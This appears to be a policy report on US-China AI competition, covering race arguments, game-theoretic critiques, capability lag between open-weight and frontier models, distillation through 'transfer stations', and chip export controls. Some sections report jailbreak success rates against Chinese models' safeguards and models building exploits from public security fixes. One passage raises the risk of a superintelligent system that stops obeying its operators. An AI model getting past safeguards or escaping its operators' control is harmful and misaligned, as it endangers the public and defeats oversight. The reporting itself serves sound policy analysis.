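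Such detectors could plausibly work by sensing magnetic fields. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the magnetic field around it, and superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, can be used to make extremely sensitive magnetic sensors. They must be kept very cold, which is awkward at sea. AI is beginning to show promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when the paper appeared. Engineers also use AI to pick out faint magnetic signals from noise and combine them with other kinds of evidence.

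Supporters of an American lead see the case as a warning about coming second. The paper lists three NATO countries and Russia as the states that treat hidden submarines as central to deterrence. It does not list China, so the United States has more to lose from better detectors than its main rival does. A breakthrough might also come as a surprise, because much of the research could take place inside a data centre, where foreign observers would see little of it.

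The tenfold figure is an assumption, and Pruet and colleagues say that nobody can yet forecast how much AI will speed up science. They contrast the chief executive of Microsoft, who wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, with the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could even slow science down by helping researchers make good predictions from wrong theories. A navy that discovered a better sensor would also have to manufacture huge numbers of the sensors and spread them across the oceans, while its rival used the same advances in materials to make submarines harder to detect. The example is a good reason to keep up with the science and to avoid relying on submarines alone, but it is weaker evidence that whoever makes the discovery first will win.

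### A lead that lets democracies set the rules

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) attributes the technology race to the two countries' different preferences about world order, and sees AI as a means of gaining the power to shape that order. On this view, the leading country gains more than military strength.

President Trump's foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". This suggests a decisive victory, but the government's web page for the plan gives a more commercial explanation, that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". If most of the world's companies and governments build on American chips and models, American technical choices become the default. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser,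 similarly says that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's".

Anthropic puts more weight on having the best models. It argues that authoritarian governments have always been limited by their need for many people to watch and punish the rest, and that powerful AI could do much of that work instead. Anthropic also believes that the countries that build the most capable systems first will shape the norms for using them, and it wants those countries to be democracies.

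Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028, mainly by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models. It argues that when two countries are close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A wide lead would ease both pressures and give Washington more influence in talks with Beijing about safety.

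Anthropic cites evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations as of last year. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures give good reason to worry about Chinese models, but an American lead would not stop criminals from using those models.

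The lead would also make AI safer only if someone used the extra time for safety. Hegseth's strategy aims to extend the lead by moving even faster. American companies also compete with one another, and an 18-month lead over China would not give OpenAI any lead over Google. Anthropic's argument therefore works best alongside rules that bind all American developers, which a government trying to move quickly may not want to write.

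Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute doubts that a technology carries the values of its makers. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), he recalls that American engineers designed the internet to be open and hard to control, yet China turned its part of the network into a system for surveillance and censorship, with help from American companies. Drexel still wants the United States to compete, but thinks it needs a clearer idea of what democratic AI is for and more interest in diplomacy.

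### Who profits from talk of a race?

Many of the people who argue for a lead would make money from the policies they recommend. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in the Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing his essay, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Transformer, which reports these cases, also reports that in 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched a huge project to build human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim about China was "just being used as a sales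 pitch".

Companies have used the same argument against regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The law professor Gilad Abiri calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that it survives because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians like simple stories. When Trump published his AI Action Plan, the White House collected praise from across the technology industry in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), starting with Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.

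Anthropic and Nvidia define the national interest very differently. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips and action against distillation, both of which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which sells chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Critics also have financial backers. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks that has also funded think tanks on the other side of this debate. These interests and funding ties don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to evidence than to the number of executives who agree.

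### Is there a finish line?

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, thinks the image of a race misleads policymakers. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he argues that the United States and China are competing in many fields at once and that leading in one does not automatically mean leading in the others. The United States might keep the best models while China leads in cheap AI for factories and robots. Kahl considers this outcome likely and calls it "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity".

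Officials also have not agreed on what victory would look like. In the podcast *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), Kahl says some hawks hope to contain China until its government collapses, as the Soviet government did. He considers this infeasible and probably reckless. He wants the United States to remain secure, prosperous and in control of its own affairs while China continues to exist.

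Arbel and Tokson extend the point about finish lines. The race to the Moon ended when someone landed there, but a country that builds a better military AI must then build another. They argue that the only lasting way to win would be to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation until it submits. If officials have any of this in mind, they should tell voters.

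The early history of the atomic bomb supports them. The American monopoly lasted only four years, as both Drexel and Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* note. The United States did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. A technical lead ends a contest only if a government is prepared to use it in ways that most Americans would find abhorrent. But Drexel adds that it would have been catastrophic if America's adversaries had got the bomb first, so even a temporary lead can be worth a great deal.

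Arbel and Tokson also believe that a leader's advances help its rivals catch up. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it kept its methods quiet, but the release showed that models could improve by reasoning for longer before answering. Competitors then knew which approach to pursue, and DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. Some American and allied leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson attribute this to factories and manufacturing know-how, which are harder to copy than software.

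Arbel and Tokson's criticism fairly applies to the Action Plan, which compares the AI race to the space race, and to President Trump, who declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It applies less to people who want a steady edge. Hegseth expects the race he describes to continue for the foreseeable future, and Anthropic writes that the word "race" can give a false impression of a finish line. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having, but they object to treating it as so valuable that the government stops weighing costs and benefits the way it would for drugs or cars.

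There is also some doubt about whether China is racing to build superintelligence. Transformer reports that China's main national plan for AI does not mention superintelligence or human-level AI, and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. Its government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power for a single project. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. This is a strong point against the decisive version of the argument, in which the United States must hurry because China is hurrying. China could still have military ambitions for AI, and Anthropic's examples suggest that it has plenty.

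Talk of a race may change that. Each country's spending on AI can look aggressive to the other, which then spends more. When the Action Plan came out, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that its opening line about "global dominance" had made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue against the decisive version using its supporters' own assumptions. These are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that a race would then be disastrous for the United States even if it was winning.

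The immediate danger is a Chinese attack. If an American superintelligence would leave China at America's mercy, Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to stop the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres. They might hold back if they did not understand what was at stake, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. They might also hold back if they did not know how far the project had got, but data centres on that scale are very hard to hide. Or they might expect to win themselves, but then the race would be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety. If Chinese spies can steal the research, the American lead disappears, and if they cannot, China has more reason to attack.

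Even if no attack came, the United States would have to control the AI it had built. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be catastrophic if it stopped obeying its operators. A decisive lead also requires very rapid improvement, which leaves engineers little time to check whether their methods of control still work.

Success would also give the few people in charge of the system as great an advantage over Congress, the courts and the army as over China. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of the argument, warns that a coup, a sophisticated hack or one corrupt official could then end American democracy.

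Supporters of racing may accept all this and reply that the alternative is worse. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which those supporters would be right. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence. If they hold back, they see a 20 percent chance that China will build it, and they consider every result of that as terrible as losing control themselves. They will choose to build it because 10 percent is the smaller risk.

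That calculation treats China's behaviour as fixed, but Katzke and Futerman think China's behaviour depends on what the United States does. They model the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0.

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. With these numbers, holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so a country needs only a little confidence that its rival will hold back too.

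The result depends heavily on the score of 2 for a country that races alone. Someone who believes that the United States could win safely and remain a democracy might raise that score to 12. Racing would then be better whatever China did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race although both would be better off if neither did. Supporters and critics of racing therefore disagree largely about how good it would be to win. Katzke and Futerman have strong reasons for a low score, but they cannot prove that it is correct, and they take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

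Other critics of racing doubt that China would attack. Rendall and colleagues consider war a serious danger, but they acknowledge that many policymakers dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might not stop an AI programme, and that both countries have nuclear weapons. Neither seems likely to go to war over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might provoke a similar crisis. Some strategists hope to use the threat of sabotage to promote stability.

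Pruet and colleagues conclude more generally that if AI brings its benefits gradually, the country that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. That country has a much stronger reason to strike first if a small lead can suddenly become decisive. The trap is therefore a serious objection to seeking a decisive lead but a weak one to seeking a steady edge. Katzke and Futerman agree that the United States can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

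Chinese officials may find it hard to tell whether the United States wants to limit the spread of dangerous AI or gain military supremacy. Anthropic's plan calls for a wide lead while AI is helping to build its own successors, and its chief executive has written hopefully about an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand. A wider lead leaves more room for safety, but it also gives Beijing more reason to fear that it will never catch up.

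### Does adoption matter more than the best model?

The best AI model is of little use to an army that cannot put it to work. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effects of AI depend mainly on how well organisations absorb it. He compared an army that cannot do so to someone who is offered a feast but whose "jaw is wired shut". Pruet and colleagues also suggest measuring how long a country would take to redirect its computing power to national purposes in an emergency. A country with far more chips than its rival might still do badly in a crisis if those chips were scattered among private companies and the rival could mobilise faster.

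In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Jim Mitre divide the contest into five races: innovation, use by national-security organisations, use in the economy, influence over the world's AI technology, and a race to the bottom that Kahl says both countries should avoid. In his conversation with Chivvis, Kahl said the United States was ahead in innovation, but China was either much closer or already winning in almost every other race.

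Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the case for seeking a lead in AI depends on how the technology develops. He explains in *The AI Balance of Power* that many smaller AI powers hope using AI widely will matter as much as inventing it. If AI can rapidly improve itself and building it still takes enormous amounts of energy and money, these countries may never catch up with the leaders. If progress is slower, a country with the second-best models and the best-trained users could do very well.

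Anthropic ranks model quality first, but it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. Hegseth's 30-day rule is meant to prevent that. It also means soldiers will use models that have been public for less than a month, before anyone has had much time to discover how they fail.

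## How fast do capabilities spread, and how long does a lead last?

Hegseth's 30-day rule makes sense only if a month's head start is useful, which depends on how soon a rival has a similar model. Capability lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a frontier model and when it appears in a rival's model or an open-weight one. Both framings depend on this lag. A company that withholds a dangerous model from the public delays access to its capabilities only until other developers offer an equivalent. The value of a military lead depends on what the leading country can do before its rival catches up.

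Someone who worries mainly about China needs to know how far behind China's best model is, public or private, while for terrorism the lag that matters is that of the best downloadable model, whoever made it. The two lags have recently been similar because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models. In spring 2026, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2. Anthropic reports that Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models private, so the lags may diverge.

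### How a capability spreads

Developers often reach the same capability without copying anyone. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists both models' gains in hacking ability among the largest since the institute began testing in 2023. Anthropic had no control over the release of OpenAI's model, even though it could hold back its own.

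Researchers spread methods deliberately when they publish them. Nearly all frontier models are based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published openly in 2017. Companies now publish much less about their best models, but competitors can still get hints from a product launch, as DeepSeek did from OpenAI's o1, which it followed with its own model within four months.

Training a model to a given level also takes less computation over time. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used about 33 trillion trillion arithmetic operations to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 142.0 on the index. Ten months later the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-4.7, which scored 144.6 after about 4.4 trillion trillion operations, less than a seventh as many. As the required computation falls, more companies can afford to reach a given level. *Red Lines* (2026), from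 the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that make highly capable models and release them with open weights. Anyone trying to contain a capability has to account for all of these developers, because a single open release is enough to spread it.

Running a model gets cheaper too. The largest open-weight models need data-centre chips, which a criminal would probably have to rent from a company that might notice suspicious activity. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. A user can then run a model that capable at home, with no company monitoring its use.

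Theft would be the fastest route. A thief who copied a frontier model's weights could eliminate the lag in a day, and public measurements would not reveal it if the thief kept quiet. But the thief would get only one model, without the people, data and computing power behind it, and would start to fall behind again when the victim trained the next one. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives them to everyone at once, but defenders know about it.

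### Distillation and the September 2026 advisory

Distillation is common and legal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing systems. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and gives several examples. In one, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's models. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to companies short of computing power because they can pay for an expensive answer once and then reuse it.

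In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) made a much more serious accusation in a joint advisory. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. To get around regional blocks, the companies allegedly send requests through grey-market middlemen called "transfer stations", share premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switch routes automatically when a provider cuts one off. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. They advise American companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to alter their models' answers subtly so that the data is less useful.

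The agencies believe Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. If the agencies are right, some of Fable's skills reached a competitor in just over five weeks.

The details of the claims about DeepSeek are less convincing, because the advisory's dates cannot all be correct. It lists American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1 and V3. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, such as V3.2 in December 2025.

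People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that it is the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing concrete.

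The agencies infer that distillation is important from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These are good evidence of effort, but they don't show how well the Chinese models would have done without distillation. AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and that developers who use it still need advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Distillation therefore better explains how Chinese companies stay a few months behind than how they might get ahead. Blocking it would lengthen the lag considerably if it is the main explanation, but if good engineering matters just as much, American companies would gain only a little time even by blocking every transfer station.

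### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index. The test is generous to open models, which count as having caught up if they beat the older closed model in as few as 5 percent of statistical re-runs of the data. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. In October 2025 Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months, so the lag has probably not been shrinking.

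The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, which uses a different index. It measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model reached a given open model's score to the day the open model's weights became public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Several earlier flagship models were 71 to 130 days behind at release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

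By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so its lag had grown to 93 days. Defenders had 64 days to prepare for a downloadable model as good as Fable 5.1, but an official asking how far ahead the best American models were on 3 December would use the 93-day figure.

Both indexes probably understate the lag. They count only models that the public can use or that outsiders have tested widely, and American companies often have better ones that they haven't released. Developers can also tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, 8 of which have private questions. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

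The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found something similar in July when it tested GLM-5.2, then probably the best open-weight model. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 75 percent on a well-known public software engineering test, while Opus 4.8 scored 87 percent. On a private test, in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

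Even advocates of open models get similar figures from public data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag by about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

### The lag in hacking ability

An average over many subjects is of limited use in deciding whether to restrict a model for its hacking ability. AISI measured that ability directly, with 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On the networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had found that open models lagged by 6 to 10 months. The open models were also cheaper to use. One long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

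More recent tests show a similar lag at a higher level of ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a June 2026 model, on three new networks with stronger defences. Moonshot published the weights in November, so the lag on this test was about five months.

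General indexes can miss the ability that matters most. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it was only about three months behind by Raschka's measure. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that in all 41 tasks it failed at the most serious kind of exploit, which runs code of the attacker's choice on the victim's machine. The best American models succeeded in 20 on average. Kimi K3 did complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, so it could probably compromise a small, poorly defended business if someone gave it initial access to the network. Its successor matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks less than four months later, so an official who had relied on Kimi K3's failures would have had little warning.

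| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general ability | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, general ability | About 6 months |
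| AISI, July 2026 | Leading open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5, hacking | About 5 months |

### Do Chinese models have weaker safeguards?

A rival's model is more dangerous in the hands of criminals if it helps anyone who asks. The DeepSeek model that complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests is an extreme and fairly old example. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 obviously malicious requests, even when testers used well-known tricks to get around its safeguards. But it never refused to build exploits when they stated no bad purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

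Other tests had similar results. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. Anthropic cites an independent assessment in which Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, and that none of them worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the government tests support their general conclusion.

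These comparisons understate the risk from open-weight models, because a user who has the weights can remove the safeguards altogether, and CAISI did not test models altered this way. An American open-weight model such as Ergo has the same weakness, so whether a model's weights are public matters more to a determined attacker than which country it comes from.

### How much time does the lag buy?

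Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its capabilities index was rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, a model 7 points behind the leader is about six months behind. If the best downloadable model trails by that much and a frontier model gains a dangerous hacking ability today, defenders have about six months before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

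Now suppose the operators of hospitals, power grids and other critical systems need four months to find and patch the flaws that such a model could exploit. They finish with two months to spare, and restricting the frontier model has worked. If they need nine months, attackers have the downloadable model for three months while some critical systems are still open to attack. The restriction has then failed unless the lag can be lengthened or the patching sped up. Blocking distillation might add a month or two to the lag, and automatic updates might take a month or two off the patching.

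The same gap in points can also become a shorter gap in time. If AI speeds up AI research and the best score starts rising by 28 points a year, a model 7 points behind is three months behind. Even the operators who needed four months would then be too slow. An official who watched only the scores would think the American lead had not changed.

The real measurements are less consistent. At 14 points a year, Epoch AI's 8-point gap would equal a lag of nearly seven months, which is closer to its strict estimate of six months than to its headline figure of four. Defenders also lose time if they learn about a new ability late or cannot get the model that has it. And organizations finish patching at different times, so attackers can look for hospitals that haven't patched yet.

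A military lead works similarly, except that the rival also has to adopt the technology. Suppose an army gets a new model six months before its rival gets an equivalent, but takes nine months to put it to use. If the rival takes six months to adopt its own, the army is three months ahead. If the rival takes only two, the army is a month behind despite having the better model.

### Can resilience replace limits?

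Some researchers conclude that governments should put less effort into stopping capabilities from spreading and more into preparing for them. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that the cost of reaching a given capability falls so quickly that only very intrusive controls could stop its spread. She would rather use the time before a capability becomes widespread, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to strengthen society's defences.

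In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions on the spread of AI are hard to enforce and that they concentrate AI in a few companies, so one failure or theft can do great damage. They prefer many overlapping defences at the places where attacks happen, such as email filters that catch fraud whether or not an AI wrote the message.

In June, the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, responded to the restrictions on Mythos with a similar argument in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, but points out that finding flaws does not fix them, and that the people who fix software already struggle to keep up with reports of flaws. Meanwhile the Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the agency that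 helps protect American networks. Giulia Neaher, a Stimson researcher interviewed in Chen and LaMattina's *How Frontier AI Models Reshape US-China Tech Race*, suggests direct funding or tax incentives for better cybersecurity, and clearer government guidance for companies.

Supporters of open models add that defenders need them too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated a break-in with GLM-5.2 after American models refused to help. Z.ai called its next model an "open shield" and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, but admitted it could not control how people used the weights once they were public.

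The main objection is that hardening takes time too. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Defenders may also have less time than advocates of the buffer expect. Neaher thought open models would almost certainly reach Mythos's level in nine months to a year, but Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

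The case of Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, supports both sides. With early access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. A period of restricted access can bring this sort of benefit. But Mozilla publishes fixes in its public code before sending them to users, and each fix is a clue to the flaw it repairs. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. A user who merely loaded a malicious page could have lost saved passwords and files.

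Mozilla could narrow that window by sending out its updates sooner, which would be far easier than trying to recall a Chinese model. A hospital with old equipment has no fix that easy, and a country waiting for a new vaccine has even less control over the timing. A few months of restricted access are worth having for them, even though the next frontier model may arrive before they have finished preparing for the last one.

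## Does a lead depend on withholding American AI or on spreading it?

People who want the United States to stay ahead of China disagree about what to do with the technology behind its lead. Some favour denial, keeping advanced American chips and models away from Chinese companies so that they fall further behind. Others favour diffusion, selling American chips and models to as many countries as possible so that the world comes to depend on them. Officials often promise both. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, describes the country in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as committed both to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" and to keeping sensitive technology from threatening national security.

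Of the two strategies, only withholding American AI resembles nonproliferation, because both involve refusing to share technology. But withholding targets one very capable country rather than anyone who might misuse a dangerous model. Spreading American AI can undermine nonproliferation, and how much it does so depends on what Americans sell or give away.

| What Americans export | What the customer receives | What Americans can do about misuse |
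|---|---|---|
| Chips | Machines that can train or run any model, including a Chinese one | Refuse to sell more, though they rarely see what the chips are doing |
| Access to a hosted model | Answers to requests | Refuse requests or close the account |
| Open weights | A permanent copy of the model | Almost nothing |

If a foreign bank uses an American model over the internet, American influence grows with little added danger. Publishing the model's weights may attract more users, but some of them will be criminals.

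Winter-Levy (2024) described this disagreement in *The AI Export Dilemma*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published that December after dozens of interviews with companies, officials and scholars. Supporters of "control" wanted to share the best chips and models only with close allies, leaving out friendly but more independent countries such as India and the United Arab Emirates. Many of them expected AI to become extremely powerful within a few years. They warned that a foreign government could steal a model's weights from a data centre in its territory, or seize the data centre, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. They also argued that every extra country in the race would leave developers less time for safety testing.

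Supporters of diffusion mostly expected slower progress. They pointed to commercial satellites, where American export controls may have helped foreign competitors grow. Saudi Arabia, which could not freely buy American chips, was already forming joint ventures with Chinese companies and had invested in Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai.

A third camp wanted Washington to sell AI with conditions attached, such as safety standards or closer alignment with American foreign policy. This works only if the seller can later withhold the product, so it suits chips and hosted models much better than published weights.

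### From the first chip controls to the Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration introduced the first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan had said in a speech that the United States had long been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies, but that it now needed "as large of a lead as possible" in the most advanced chips. Under the new rule, companies needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, to send China any chip that exceeded limits on both its calculating speed and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. The second limit matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. The rule also covered machines for making advanced chips. BIS mentioned weapons of mass destruction among its reasons, but the rule mainly served denial, since the limits applied to nearly every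 buyer in China, including companies that run shopping apps.

Nvidia soon designed chips for China that calculated just as fast but exchanged data slowly enough to stay under the second limit. In October 2023 BIS closed that gap by judging chips on their computing power alone. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has much less computing power but moves data in and out of memory very quickly. That makes it poor for training large models but quite good for running them.

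In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly limited the spread of American AI. It sorted the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, and China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries could each import roughly 50,000 advanced chips over three years, or more if the buyers met security conditions. American cloud companies that wanted general permission to build data centres abroad had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

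The Diffusion Rule also contained the first American export control on model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 100 trillion trillion operations, about three times Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. BIS exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, because restricting it would achieve little when anyone could download an equivalent. The control would therefore have loosened whenever the best open model improved.

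The rule combined several aims. Its limits on China were meant to deny that country American AI, and its conditions for the middle group were meant to give the United States leverage. Its security requirements for data centres would have made it harder for anyone to steal a model, which supporters of nonproliferation also want.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department called the rule too burdensome and objected that it treated dozens of friendly countries as second-tier. Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, and that week he announced large data-centre deals there and in the United Arab Emirates. The decision favoured spreading American AI. The administration kept the older controls on China but dropped the only export control on model weights and did not replace it.

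### Selling the H20 and H200 to China

The administration's policy towards China itself was less steady. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that it halted sales of the H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". He was applying the argument for diffusion to the country that supporters of denial most want to exclude. In August the government negotiated a 15 percent share of the revenue from these sales, which raised money but advanced neither diffusion nor denial.

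The H200 was a much bigger concession, because its rated computing speed is more than six times the H20's. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) traces the concession to months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and to a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, after which Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers. From January 2026, BIS considered applications case by case. The chips, which are made in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. Huang, whose company had billions of dollars at stake, thought that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

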